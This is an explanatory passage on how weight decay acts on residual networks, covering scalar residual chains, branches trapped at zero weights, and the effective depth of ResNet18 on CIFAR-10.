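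In a chain of single numbers, each residual layer multiplies its input by 1 + w_i, so the end-to-end map is 1 when all the weights are zero. The map's derivative with respect to each weight is then also 1, so gradient descent moves the weights unless the target is 1. With three such layers, a target of 2 and weight decay λ = 0.1, training from zero weights ends at a map of 1.98, whereas an ordinary three-layer chain started at zero stays there. Stronger decay pulls the residual chain's map towards 1, as in the continuous model of Taghvaei and colleagues.

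Real residual layers usually multiply several weight matrices together before the addition, and decay can still trap such a branch at zero. When the rest of the network is fixed, zero weights remain a local minimum for a linear branch with three or more matrices, and for one with two matrices if the signal reaching the branch is below λ. If one branch collapses, its layer stops contributing, but the rest of the network can still learn.

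A whole residual network can collapse only through the parts that signals cannot bypass. Ziyin and colleagues point out that ResNets change the width of their hidden layers several times, and each time the skip connection uses a learned linear map instead of the identity. They estimate that ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 therefore behaves like a network with between 5 and 18 layers, deep enough for zero to be a local minimum in the linear theory. The estimate leaves out ResNet18's batch normalization, which rescales the hidden values and so largely cancels the effect of shrinking the weights before it.
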